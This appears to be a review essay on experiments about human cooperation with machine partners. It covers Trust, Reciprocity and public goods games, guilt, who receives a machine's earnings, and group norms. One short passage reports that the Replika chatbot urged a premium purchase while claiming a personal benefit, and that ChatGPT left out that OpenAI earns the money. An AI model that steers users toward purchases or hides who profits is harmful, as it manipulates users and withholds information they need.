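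In the Stag Hunt, among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 98 percent cooperated with a human and 91 percent with a machine, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.038). The researchers attributed it to lower confidence, since participants were less sure that the machine would do as they had predicted. That explanation is reasonable because cooperating with a defector in this game earns nothing, but being less sure of a machine is itself a mild form of mistrust. The numbers are also small, with seven people defecting against a machine they expected to cooperate and two against a human.

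Participants' written reasons also suggest that similar cooperation rates can hide different motives. Karpus and colleagues hired two raters to classify the reasons. People who cooperated with a machine were more likely to give selfish reasons, while people who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual benefit. This fits the choices participants made. A selfish player who expects cooperation should also cooperate in the Stag Hunt and in the first role of the Trust game, the two cases where people cooperated with machines about as often as with humans.

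### Three decisions in the Reciprocity game

In the Trust game, player two has an excuse for taking all the points: player one stood to gain from handing over the decision, so may have taken a selfish gamble that deserves no thanks. Karpus and colleagues invented the Reciprocity game to remove that excuse. They used it in their ninth experiment, which had 326 participants, and everyone who faced a machine played in the first role.

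Player one first chooses whether to stop or go on. Going on makes sense only if player one expects player two to go on as well, so the researchers treated this choice as a prediction and did not ask for one separately. When paired with a human, 89 of 103 people (86 percent) went on, compared with 109 of 120 (91 percent) when paired with a machine.

Player two then has the same choice, with no reason to go on except kindness. Of the human players who reached this point, 55 percent went on.

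Player one then chooses between sharing the four stars and taking them all, knowing what player two has just done. When player two was human, 21 of 49 people shared (43 percent), compared with 11 of 51 (22 percent) when player two was a machine. Fear cannot explain the gap, because nobody moves after player one. Doubts about the partner's motives are also an unlikely explanation, at least if participants followed the logic of the game.

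People were less generous in the Reciprocity game than in the Trust game, even to humans who had been kind to them. The payoffs may explain why. Exploiting the partner brings an extra dollar in the Reciprocity game but only sixty cents in the Trust game. It also leaves the total unchanged at four stars in the Reciprocity game, whereas in the Trust game it reduces the total from 140 points to 100. In the model of guilt and envy described earlier, taking all four stars is worth 4 − 4*b*, so a player shares only if the guilt weight *b* is above 0.5, compared with 0.3 in the Trust game.

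In a 2026 review of the field, Yasseri and colleagues distinguish responding to a partner's actions from feeling an obligation to reciprocate. The Reciprocity game shows that the two can occur separately. Player one expected kind treatment from the machine but usually felt free to give nothing back.

The guilt ratings are consistent with this. In the last stage of this game, people who had exploited a kind machine felt significantly less guilty than people who had exploited a kind human (*p* = 0.0003). This was the starkest contrast among the feelings that Karpus and colleagues asked about. The Next Web (2021) quoted Bahador Bahrami, a neuroscientist and one of the researchers, as saying that people are "fine with letting the machine down".

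People who exploited a human did not feel very guilty either. In their 2025 follow-up, Karpus and colleagues pooled the American data from the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Average guilt on the scale of 0 to 6 was 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting a machine. These averages include only people who exploited their partner. Those who would have felt worst about exploiting a human presumably cooperated instead, so the real difference in guilt may be larger than 0.8 points.

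It is also unclear whether a lack of guilt led people to exploit the machine. Participants rated their feelings after seeing the result, and taking the machine's points may have led some to decide that a machine didn't matter. To show that a lack of guilt was the cause, researchers would have to change how guilty people expected to feel and see whether their choices changed.

### Out-groups and calculation

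Karpus and colleagues argue that their results do not fit de Melo and Terada's 2019 suggestion that people might cooperate less with machines because they treat them as an out-group. An earlier meta-analysis of studies with human players found that people cooperate less with out-groups because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants in the 2021 experiments did not expect less from machines. The researchers add that this does not make machines part of the in-group, since people may expect cooperation from other humans because of human psychology, and from machines because they believe machines are reliable and well disposed.

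The argument works better against distrust of an out-group than against indifference to one. Someone can expect an outsider to behave well and still care little whether the outsider earns anything, and in the second role of the Trust game, only how much they care matters. The evidence on human out-groups makes this explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out that people treat machines as an unusual kind of outsider.

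Participants may also have seen their human partners as members of their own group. They read that their partner was online "like you", and Karpus and colleagues cite a study that found that workers on Mechanical Turk favour one another. If that happened here, part of the gap reflects loyalty to fellow workers, and the gap might shrink if the human were a stranger from outside the group. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend repeating the experiments with other groups of people.

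Another explanation is that people think harder when they face a machine. According to one theory, cooperation is an intuitive response that weakens when people stop to think. *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior*, by Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues, makes this claim in its title and extends it to cooperation with competitive out-groups. If a machine partner makes the game feel like a puzzle, people might work out the most profitable move and play it without caring any less about the other side.

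This idea fits the choices rather well, so it deserves a serious test. A calculating player would defect in the second role of the Trust game, and would cooperate in the Stag Hunt with a partner who seemed likely to do the same. Karpus and colleagues reject the idea based on supplementary analyses, including comparisons of reaction times, but reaction times are only an indirect sign of how people reach a decision. All participants had also just passed a test on calculating payoffs, which may have put everyone in a calculating mood. A stronger test would make some participants in both conditions choose under time pressure.

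The researchers offered two explanations of their own but tested neither. People may dislike unequal outcomes less when the one who falls behind is a machine. Or people may cooperate with one another because each recognises that the other is giving something up. In this view, a human who cooperates has weighed selfish interests against shared ones and settled on a compromise. If people believe that a program just pursues the goal it was given, they may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice that calls for one in return.

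### How well the findings hold up

Karpus and colleagues ran experiments 5 to 8 in 2020 to test whether the way they had introduced the machine mattered. Their earlier instructions said that the machine was meant to respond to outcomes as people do. That sentence alone may have led participants to expect the machine to cooperate like a person, in which case the instructions would have created the trust that the study measured. One version of the new instructions dropped the sentence. Another kept it and added that the machine's earnings would go to an institution.

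With either version, participants again expected no less cooperation from the machine than from a human, and the 422 people who played the Trust game were still inclined to exploit it. The original description therefore doesn't seem to have created the trust. Participants may already have associated the word "AI" with cooperation, or, having no experience of such a partner, they may have expected it to act as a human would.

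The result for Chicken was weaker. A larger share of the 214 participants in Chicken cooperated with the machine than in 2019. Karpus and colleagues attribute the rise to somewhat less exploitation, more caution about risk, and a greater general willingness to cooperate, perhaps because the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. But everyone in these four experiments faced a machine, so the rate of cooperation with humans used for comparison seems to date from before the pandemic. People might also have cooperated more with humans in 2020, in which case the gap narrowed less than it appeared to.

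The statistical evidence for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma was not very strong. The *p* values were 0.025 and 0.028, and both came from one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so give half the *p* value of a two-tailed test. The two-tailed values would be about 0.051 and 0.055, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the 2025 paper, Karpus and colleagues defend the choice because algorithm exploitation predicts a difference in only one direction. That reason is legitimate, but it is more convincing when researchers register the prediction before they collect data. Karpus and colleagues did this for experiments 5 to 9 but not for the first four.

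Where participants expected less cooperation from a machine, the researchers also tested that difference one-tailed. This made it easier to find evidence of mistrust, the rival hypothesis, but they still found no significant difference. The Chicken and Prisoner's Dilemma results also support each other, and combining them with a standard method gives a two-tailed *p* of about 0.006. The Trust result would be significant under any reasonable test, and the last decision in the Reciprocity game has a two-tailed *p* of about 0.02.

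A less obvious weakness is that participants in the machine condition must have played after those in the human condition, because the researchers needed the human cooperation rates to program the machine to match them. People who sign up in a different week may differ a little in how generous they are. The 41-point gap in the Trust game is too large to be explained by that, but the 13-point gaps in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are easier to doubt.

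The small stakes alone cannot explain why people treated machines and humans differently, since the payoffs were the same for both. They may affect the size of the difference, because it is easier to be kind to a stranger when it costs sixty cents. Karpus and colleagues reply in general terms that humans in their games cooperated with each other at well-known rates, and describe the results as a proof of concept for further research on interactions outside the laboratory.

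*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses the concern about relying on one online marketplace, since its 1,847 participants came from a different platform, Prolific. They played ten repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against humans, an algorithm that imitated human players, or an algorithm that had learned to maximise its own earnings. They knew which kind of opponent they had. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability of 40, 55 or 85 percent, depending on the group.

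People cooperated less with the imitator than with humans at all three probabilities of another round. When that probability was 85 percent, they cooperated in the first round of 77 percent of games against humans and 65 percent of games against the imitator. At 40 percent, they did so in 41 percent and 26 percent of games. These rates exclude the first three games, which the researchers treated as practice. The gap widened as participants gained experience, so an initial reaction to an unfamiliar partner can't fully explain it. But in a repeated game, people may cooperate less in the first round out of mistrust as well as a wish to exploit their partner, so the study supports the machine penalty more directly than it supports the 2021 explanation.

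In LMU Munich's press release, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy said that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise it will cooperate "no matter what". She gave the example of self-driving cars stuck in their own traffic jams because nobody lets them in. The paper also includes a warning that publicly promising benevolent AI could make people readier to exploit it, and that machines which learn from such treatment may become less cooperative too. But the 2021 experiments did not test Deroy's claim, because the machines cooperated only as often as people did and nobody told participants to expect more.

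The earnings-maximising algorithm that Blonski and colleagues trained fit Deroy's description more closely. When each round had an 85 percent chance of being followed by another, the algorithm opened every game by cooperating. Participants opened with cooperation in about 57 percent of their games against it, 20 percentage points less often than against humans. They earned an average of 87 points a round, while the algorithm earned 56.

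## Explanations tested from 2023 to 2025

People may exploit machines simply because it hurts nobody, since a program that ends a game with fewer points than its human opponent has lost nothing it could have spent. Karpus and colleagues had ruled out several other explanations in 2021, including a wish to beat machines. But their experiments left open whether people exploit machines because it hurts nobody, because a programmed partner makes no sacrifice, or because people think machines feel little.

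### Who gets the machine's money

Most experimenters never told participants what would happen to the money a machine won. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 studies and found no mention of this in 132 of them. In 14 studies, participants read that the machine earned the money, and in five they read that nobody would receive it. In the remaining nine, the money went to a person, either the programmer (two studies) or someone uninvolved (seven studies).

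To find out how much this matters, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of them decision makers. Each decision maker played one game for 30 rounds and was paid for one round drawn at random. A third of them played a dictator game, in which they chose between two ways of splitting money, one better for themselves and one better for their partner. The rest were second movers in a reciprocity game, in which the first mover could either choose a fixed split or let the second mover make the same kind of choice as in the dictator game. Letting the second mover choose was kind when the first mover gave up a better payoff to do so, and unkind when the fixed split would have been better for the second mover.

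Machine partners in the reciprocity game imitated the choices of human first movers. The table shows how often people picked the more generous option across both games and how much weight they gave to the partner's payoff when they were ahead.

| Partner | Who receives the partner's money | Generous choices | Weight on the partner when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 30% | 0.35 |
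| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24% | 0.24 |
| Machine | The programmer | 24% | 0.25 |
| Machine | The machine | 13% | about 0 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% | about 0 |
| Machine | Participants not told | 14% | about 0 |

Participants were about 15 points less generous to a machine than to a human partner when they weren't told what would happen to the machine's earnings. The gap shrank to about six points when they knew that a person would receive the money, so the lack of a known beneficiary accounts for roughly three fifths of it. Generosity did not differ significantly depending on whether the beneficiary was the programmer, who had done some work for the money, or a participant who had done nothing.

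The weights in the last column are the guilt weight *b* in the model of guilt and envy described earlier. A player who is ahead will give up *b*/(1 − *b*) units of their own money to raise the partner's payoff by one unit. For each pound the partner gains, that is a little over 50 pence with a human and just over 30 pence with a machine that earns money for a person. The envy weight *a* stayed close to zero for every partner. The 2016 finding that people feel little guilt about exploiting machines therefore seems to hold only when no person stands to lose.

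Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated a weight for gratitude, *g*, which is the extra concern people have for a partner who has just been kind. It was 0.13 with a human and practically zero with a machine that earned money for nobody. In the 2021 Trust game, player two has already seen player one cooperate, so both *b* and *g* apply. Taking everything is worth 100 × (1 − *b* − *g*) and sharing is worth 70, so player two shares if *b* + *g* is above 0.3. By these estimates, the sum is 0.48 for a human partner and at most about 0.06 for such a machine. An average player would therefore share with the human and take everything from the machine, as most participants did in 2021.

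The researchers also sorted participants into types, and the share classed as spiteful rose from 11 percent with human partners to 55 percent when nobody received the machine's money. That label is hard to take literally, because the average weights in that condition were close to zero, which suggests indifference more than spite, and keeping money from a partner that has no use for it harms nobody. When there was no human beneficiary and the generous option did not raise the combined total, only 3 to 5 percent chose it, probably out of confusion or to look good to the experimenter.

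Participants who received no information behaved much like those who read that the machine kept the money. Afterwards, 42 percent of them said that nobody got it, compared with 18 percent of a separate group of 150 people who read the same instructions but did not play. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believed whatever made it easier to be selfish.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Non-players were more likely than players to say that the experimenter kept the money (21 percent against 4 percent), but money that nobody receives also stays with the experimenter. The answers "nobody" and "the experimenter" together account for 46 percent of players and 40 percent of non-players. The groups may have differed mainly in how they described the same outcome, although "nobody" is perhaps the more comfortable answer for someone who has just kept the money.

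These results affect how to read older experiments that compared a paid human with a machine whose earnings went unmentioned. Those experiments varied both what the partner was and whether anybody benefited, so the machine penalty they found is probably larger than the penalty for a machine that plainly works for someone. In the 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, for example, participants cooperated less once they learned that their partner was a bot, but they had no information about its earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that naming a human beneficiary might restore some of the cooperation lost when people are told that their partner is a machine.

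Outside the laboratory, people often don't know who profits from a machine. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their premium versions. Replika, a companion chatbot, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT replied that it would not benefit personally, but did not mention that OpenAI would earn the money.

One result from 2021 seems to conflict with this account, because people in the Trust game still took advantage of a machine whose earnings went to an institution. But Karpus and colleagues themselves warn that this is not the same as benefiting a particular person. In the 2023 experiment, the "programmer" was one of the experimenters, who put the money into the research budget. The money ended up with an organisation in both studies, but only the 2023 participants read that it would go to a person. What participants are told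 about the recipient may matter more than who finally receives the money, although the games and the participants differed too.

The penalty does not disappear entirely even when a human clearly benefits from the machine's decisions. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who still received the payoffs. In most conditions, the other player gave two answers, one in case the person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 56 percent cooperated with the person and 49 percent with ChatGPT. In a trust game, the share of first movers who trusted their partner fell from 74 percent when the person decided to 62 percent when ChatGPT did, and second movers returned about 8 percent less on average.

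A real person lost money whenever someone defected against a cooperating ChatGPT, so the idea that nobody is hurt can't explain these gaps. Mistrust explains some of them, since participants rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and someone who expects ChatGPT to defect has a reason to defect too. But mistrust can't explain the choices of second movers in the trust game, who couldn't be betrayed. Participants also said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person. Answering side by side for a human and an AI decision-maker may have encouraged participants to treat them differently.

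In the ultimatum game, responders demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person, whereas Sanfey and colleagues had found in 2003 that people rejected fewer unfair offers from a computer. The change may be because ChatGPT had a beneficiary, since rejecting an offer punishes someone only if someone would have received the money.

### Cooperation without a sacrifice

Karpus and colleagues suggested that people may see a human's cooperation as a chosen sacrifice that deserves one in return, and a program's as just the result of its design. This explanation is hard to separate from the idea that people exploit machines because nobody is hurt, since a machine with no use for money neither loses by being exploited nor gives anything up by cooperating. A good test would keep the beneficiary the same and change only how the machine decides. In the second role of the Trust game, some participants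 could read that the program always cooperates because its makers designed it that way, and others that it weighs its owner's earnings against the joint total and sometimes favors its owner. If sacrifice matters, people should share more often with the program that could have chosen otherwise, whereas if only harm matters, the description should make no difference.

The same test would need, for comparison, a human partner who cooperated only because the rules required it. If people exploited that partner as readily as they exploit a machine, the machine's lack of choice would explain their behaviour better than the fact that it isn't human.

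Karpus and colleagues left such tests to future work. In their own replications, people in the Trust game exploited the machine whether or not the instructions compared its decisions to people's. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison was vague and did not clearly present the machine's cooperation as a sacrifice.

Von Schenk and colleagues estimated gratitude in a reciprocity game where every machine imitated human first movers in the same way, whoever received the money. When a person received the machine's earnings, participants returned kindness about as much as they did with a human partner. They showed no gratitude when no person received the earnings or when they had no information about who did. These results count against the idea that people feel no need to return programmed kindness, which predicts no gratitude in any machine condition.

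A defender of the sacrifice explanation could reply that participants were grateful to the person behind the machine, who had made no decision but would earn less because of the machine's kind move. This version is consistent with the evidence, but it drops the idea that the partner must have chosen to give something up. It relies instead on a concern about who loses money, which is close to the explanation based on harm.

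### Partners that feel and partners that plan

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish experience, the capacity to feel, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. People usually credit machines with some agency but almost no experience. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024), Oudah, Makovi and colleagues predicted that a robot's perceived experience would affect how generous people are towards it and its perceived agency would affect how much they trust it.

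In one experiment, 730 people played a dictator game and a trust game with robots whose pictures ranged from plainly mechanical to almost human. The trust game tripled the amount the participant sent, and the robot then decided how much to return. People gave more in the dictator game to robots they judged more capable of feeling, and sent more in the trust game to robots they judged more capable of planning. However, the pictures may also have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness, and the analysis compared averages for only a handful of them.

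Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 150 people, keeping the picture the same and changing the text. Participants read whether the robot could feel pain and whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control. They gave more to robots described as able to feel pain, and they trusted robots more if they were described as able to plan. Each effect appeared whether or not the robot had the other ability.

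This would explain the main pattern found in 2021. If a partner seems able to plan but not to feel, people would trust it to cooperate but then treat it less generously, and participants in the Trust game did both. But the experiments had no human partners, so they cannot show how much of the gap in how people treat humans and machines comes from perceived feeling. Participants in the last experiment also read very little about the robot besides these descriptions, and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Being able to feel pain doesn't give a robot any use for money, so the extra giving looks more like general sympathy than an attempt to meet a need.

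The description of self-control comes close to testing the sacrifice explanation, because a partner with self-control can hold back from taking more. But participants always moved first, so the experiment did not measure whether they would return a favour.

Other research connects cooperation with how people perceive a machine. Yasseri and colleagues cite work in which people's preferences among artificial partners depended on how warm and competent the partners seemed, beyond how well they performed. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that Chugunova and Sele's review found that people thought less about their partner's mind when the partner was a machine, and that the distribution of agency strongly influenced the results.

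A gender label is a simple way to make a machine seem more human. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play ten one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a different partner. After two practice-like rounds with a human and a bot that had no gender label, participants met human and AI partners labelled male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The researchers chose every partner's move at random, so partners differed only in their labels.

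Overall, participants cooperated with humans in 52 percent of rounds and with AI in 49 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their reasons for defecting differed more. When people defected, they expected a human partner to cooperate 29.5 percent of the time and an AI partner to cooperate 40.6 percent of the time.

The overall cooperation rates stayed close because two differences partly cancelled out. When these figures are converted to shares of all choices, about 14 of every 100 choices were exploitative with humans, compared with 21 with AI. Defections by people who expected their partner to defect made up about 34 of every 100 choices with humans and 30 with AI. A study that recorded only cooperation rates would therefore have found little difference between human and AI partners.

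People also carried over their treatment of men and women to AI partners. They cooperated with female-labelled humans in 62 percent of rounds and with female-labelled AI in 55 percent, but with male-labelled humans in only 39 percent and male-labelled AI in 40 percent. They defected against male-labelled partners mostly because they expected those partners to defect. Exploitation made up the largest share of defections when the partner was a female-labelled AI.

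Bazazi and colleagues conclude that giving an AI a gender can increase cooperation with it, because earlier studies with genderless machines found larger gaps between cooperation with humans and with machines. That comparison is fairly weak, because each participant in the new study met both humans and machines and may have wanted to treat them consistently. Participants may also have doubted that any of the ten partners they met in quick succession were real people. Either would shrink the gap even if gender had no effect. The study also did not measure how much feeling or agency participants saw in their partners, so it supports the mind-perception explanation only indirectly.

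### Guilt in Japan and the United States

Guilt about exploiting machines may be learned, in which case it should vary from place to place. Karpus and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2025, when they compared 600 people in Japan with the American participants in the earlier Trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma. Among Japanese participants in the second role of the Trust game, 66 percent shared with a human and 56 percent with a machine, compared with 75 and 34 percent in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41 percent of Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 42 percent with a machine. The difference between the countries was statistically clear in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The effect is therefore not equally strong everywhere, but it may still exist in Japan, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a gap as small as the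 one it observed there. Japanese participants who exploited a cooperative machine reported average guilt of 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 6, against 0.7 among Americans, and they felt about as guilty after exploiting a machine as after exploiting a human. The link between guilt and behaviour is only a correlation, and nobody knows why Japanese participants felt worse. They may see more feeling in robots, worry more about their reputation, or think more readily of a person who benefits from the machine.

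### Is it wrong to exploit a machine?

Exploiting a machine is easiest to justify when no person receives the machine's points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from 2021, defecting against such a machine always raises the participants' total earnings by 30 points, so even an unselfish player who wanted to maximise that total would defect. (The experimenter pays for the extra points, but paying participants is part of the experiment.) Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational.

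People's behaviour also depends to some extent on who benefits from it. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people were much more generous to a machine when a person would receive its money. Considerate people should act this way if they owe consideration to other people and not to software. On this view, feeling guilty about taking a machine's points would be a mistake, and not feeling guilty is no sign of bad character.

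Those who consider exploiting machines a moral failing can point out that machines outside the laboratory are nearly always used on someone's behalf. Karpus and colleagues think it unlikely that anybody will create artificial agents that benefit no human. A driver who cuts off an empty self-driving taxi may delay the passenger waiting for it. People who exploit machines without asking who bears the loss are at least careless. Participants in a study by Dvorak and colleagues cooperated less with ChatGPT even though they knew that a real person would receive its payoff.

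The habit of exploiting machines may also carry over to people. Bazazi and colleagues argue that discriminating against a gendered AI may not be a serious ethical problem in itself, but could encourage discrimination against people. Karpus and colleagues worry that people who can't tell whether a partner is human may start to exploit humans too. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither study tested them. Results from Dvorak and colleagues are mildly reassuring about the second concern. Participants who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding treated their partner about as well as one they knew was a person.

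In LMU Munich's press release, Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers behind the 2021 experiments, argues that refusing to compromise with a machine looks like a small act of self-interest to each person but can have much larger effects when everybody does it. Her argument does not depend on the machine having feelings or on any individual victim suffering much.

Some philosophers go further and argue that people can wrong the machine itself. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* argues this about care robots that befriend people without deceiving them, and links the wrong to the robot's freedom. It contrasts this with a 2019 argument by Bartek Chomanski, who objects to creating artificial servants as intelligent as humans because it would require manipulation, and who faults the makers' attitude. Both arguments concern machines far more sophisticated than the program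 in the 2021 experiments. That program cooperated at random with a fixed probability, so there is little reason to think anyone could wrong it.

If a program's earnings benefit nobody, the argument that exploiting it is reasonable is stronger than the argument against. It no longer holds if the earnings belong to someone, because that person loses as much from exploitation as a human player would.

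## Norms, rewards and punishment in groups of people and machines, 2023 to 2026

People who feel little guilt about taking a machine's points may still hold back if other people would disapprove or punish them. Cooperation in groups depends partly on social norms, which are shared expectations about how members should behave, and on the rewards and punishments that enforce them. Several experiments since 2023 have tested whether norms, rewards and punishments still sustain cooperation when some group members are machines, or when people believe they are.

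### A small society with bots in it

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 7,917 online workers took part, using a game with four roles. A Helper starts with money and either splits it evenly with a Beneficiary, who has none, or keeps it all. A Punisher watches and, if the Helper keeps everything, can give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half. A Trustor then learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much of their own money to send to that player. The amount triples, and the receiver chooses how much to return.

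Trustors were always human, but bots could take the other roles. The measure of trust was the percentage of their money that Trustors sent. The "trust gain" from an action is how much more Trustors sent to players who took it than to players who did not.

| | Everyone is human | The Beneficiary is a bot | The Helper is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% | – |
| Punishers who punished a Helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% | 42% |
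| Trust gain for a Helper who shared | 54 points | 36 points | 45 points |
| Trust gain for a Punisher who punished | 21 points | 5 points | 19 points |

People shared less with bots than with humans, and refusing to share with a bot lost them less trust. Trustors sent 14 percent of their money to someone who had given a human nothing, but 27 percent to someone who had given a bot nothing. Sharing with a bot earned roughly as much trust as sharing with a human, with trustors sending 63 percent and 68 percent respectively.

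Fear of punishment alone would not make a selfish Helper share, even with a human. A Helper who shares nothing with a human has a 48 percent chance of losing half their money, so they end up with 76 percent of it on average, compared with 50 percent if they share. If the Beneficiary is a bot, a Helper who shares nothing ends up with about 87 percent on average. A selfish Helper's only reason to share is therefore the money that Trustors send, and that reason is also weaker when the Beneficiary is a bot.

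Makovi and colleagues suggest that people share with bots mainly to show other people that they are trustworthy. Participants' own explanations support this only in part. They cited moral principles much less often when the Beneficiaries were bots (21 percent) than when they were human (47 percent), but they mentioned impressing Trustors or getting more money from them only slightly less often (30 percent with bots and 35 percent with humans).

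Participants did not think bots wanted money, but they agreed that bots behave as if they want it. They rarely thought about the people who might be behind a bot. Researchers classified the written reasons of 3,833 people, and only one of them considered the experimenters' welfare when thinking about a bot's welfare.

### What people think others think

Trustors may have been lenient because they were unsure whether the norm of sharing applies to bots. In a further study, 2,514 people estimated how many others thought that Helpers should share, or that Punishers should punish, with a possible bonus for accuracy. They then said how much they would trust each kind of player in a hypothetical game.

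The trust gain for Helpers who shared was about 2.6 points higher for every additional 10 percentage points of agreement that participants perceived about sharing. This held after the researchers controlled for each participant's own view of the norm and for how many Helpers they expected to share. For punishing, the increase was about 1.1 points. The links are real but small, and the full model explained less than 7 percent of the variation in trust gains. Participants also underestimated the agreement in every version of the game, which suggests that accurate information might help.

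In one study, Trustors returned about a year after their original decisions and were told that 93 percent of participants in a similar study thought Helpers should share. The trust gain for bots that shared with humans rose from 44 to 55 points, but people who shared with bots gained no clear advantage. In a second study, other Trustors were randomly assigned to read either that a majority held this view or nothing. The trust gain for people who shared with bots rose from 37 to 46 points, but the gain for bots that shared did not clearly change.

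The two experiments found an effect in opposite places, so they only weakly support either effect. Both analyses also excluded participants who did not believe the message. In the randomised experiment, this removed about a fifth of those who read the message but nobody from the comparison group, which did not receive one. People who readily believe that most others favour sharing with bots may already trust sharers more, so excluding those who doubted the message could explain some of the increase.

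Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers, was more confident when he spoke to Dolan (2023) for *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives*. He said that attempts to make bots look human had been disappointing, and that it was better to make people aware that many others already favour cooperating with bots. This approach is appealing because it requires no pretence about what the bot is, but it will work only where most people do favour cooperating.

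### Rewards and punishments in a public goods game

Group members can also enforce a norm directly. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, put 1,988 people in the United States into groups of four for 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 20 tokens a round, worth ten cents in total. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6, so each token contributed gave every member 0.4 tokens.

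Every player was human, but some participants believed that their three partners were computer programs, so the comparison isolated the effect of the label.

Each group played under one of five sets of rules. In the baseline, players saw only the total in the pot. In the feedback condition, they saw what each member had contributed. The other three conditions kept this feedback and added an option. In one, players could spend 4 tokens to give another player 12. In another, they could spend 4 to take 12 away, and in the last they could choose either for each partner. The gap in the table is the 95 percent confidence interval for how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

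| Condition | Gap in contributions, out of 20 tokens | Rewards given to supposed humans | Rewards given to supposed machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4 to 4.0 | – | – |
| Feedback | 1.5 to 5.8 | – | – |
| Rewards only | 2.2 to 5.9 | 73% of chances | 47% of chances |
| Punishments only | 1.0 to 4.2 | – | – |
| Both | −1.5 to 2.3 | 46% of chances | 31% of chances |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions, whether people thought their partners were humans or machines, so the gap between the two groups remained. When both were available, there was no longer clear evidence of a gap. Compared with the average of the rewards-only and punishments-only conditions, people contributed 1.8 tokens more when they thought their partners were machines (*p* = 0.025) and about one token less when they thought they were human, though that decrease could easily be chance (*p*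 = 0.17). Roughly a third of the narrowing therefore came from people contributing less when they thought their partners were human.

To find out why combining rewards with punishment helped only when people thought their partners were machines, Makovi and colleagues looked at what people did after receiving rewards. When only rewards were available, people who thought their partners were human kept their contributions steady once they had earned some rewards. People who thought their partners were machines cut theirs after two or three rewards, as if to test whether they could contribute less and still be rewarded. They stopped doing this when partners could also punish. People who thought their partners were human did little such testing, so adding punishment brought no further gain.

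The threat of punishment seems to have mattered more than its use, because players punished in only 2 to 4 percent of their chances to do so. The explanation fits the data (*p* = 0.022 for the relevant difference), but the researchers proposed it after seeing the pattern and describe it as exploratory. They also recruited people for different conditions on different days, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

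Allowing both rewards and punishment closed the gap in contributions but not in rewards. People rewarded supposed machines 31 percent of the times they could, and supposed humans 46 percent. The gap in rewards matters because each reward costs the giver 4 tokens and brings the recipient 12, a net gain of 8. If everyone rewarded everyone, each player would gain 24 tokens a round, twice what each would gain if everyone contributed everything. When only rewards were allowed, each player lost about 6 tokens a round because people rewarded supposed machines less often, and about 2.5 because they contributed less.

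Closing the gap also reduced participants' earnings. Their average bonus was $4.21 with rewards alone and $3.83 with both rewards and punishment, partly because they rewarded each other less when they could also punish. The combination therefore suits an online community only if treating people and machines equally matters more than what everybody earns. Makovi and colleagues likewise recommend rewards alone for raising cooperation overall, because punishment can cause resentment among people.

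### One machine among people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, first posted in January 2026, found no difference in cooperation between people who believed one member of their group was an AI and people who believed all the members were human. In the experiment, 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one scripted bot. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

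Contributions began at about 40 to 50 of 100 tokens and drifted down to 30 to 40 under both labels. The researchers had predicted that people would contribute less with an AI in the group, but the estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and a formal test ruled out one larger than five. People gave more after the rest of the group had given more, and they tended to repeat their own contribution from the previous round, with no difference between the labels in either pattern.

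The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated the three people in a group as independent even though they respond to one another. The five-token limit was also not preregistered. Still, the estimate is so close to zero that a large effect of the label is unlikely.

Participants saw only the group's total after each round, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed. They also could not talk to it, or reward or punish anyone. The researchers regard the anonymous feedback as the main limit on their result, since people can hardly react to a machine's behaviour if they can't pick it out. Contributions followed much the same course whether the bot gave everything or nothing. People might respond very differently to an AI whose free-riding was visible.

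However, anonymous feedback can't be the whole explanation. Players in the 2025 baseline also saw only the total, yet they contributed about three fewer tokens out of 20 when they thought all their partners were machines. In the same baseline, Makovi and colleagues found no difference from all-human groups when participants believed that only one or two partners were machines. The presence of other people therefore seems to matter more than the kind of feedback, a possibility *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* also raises.

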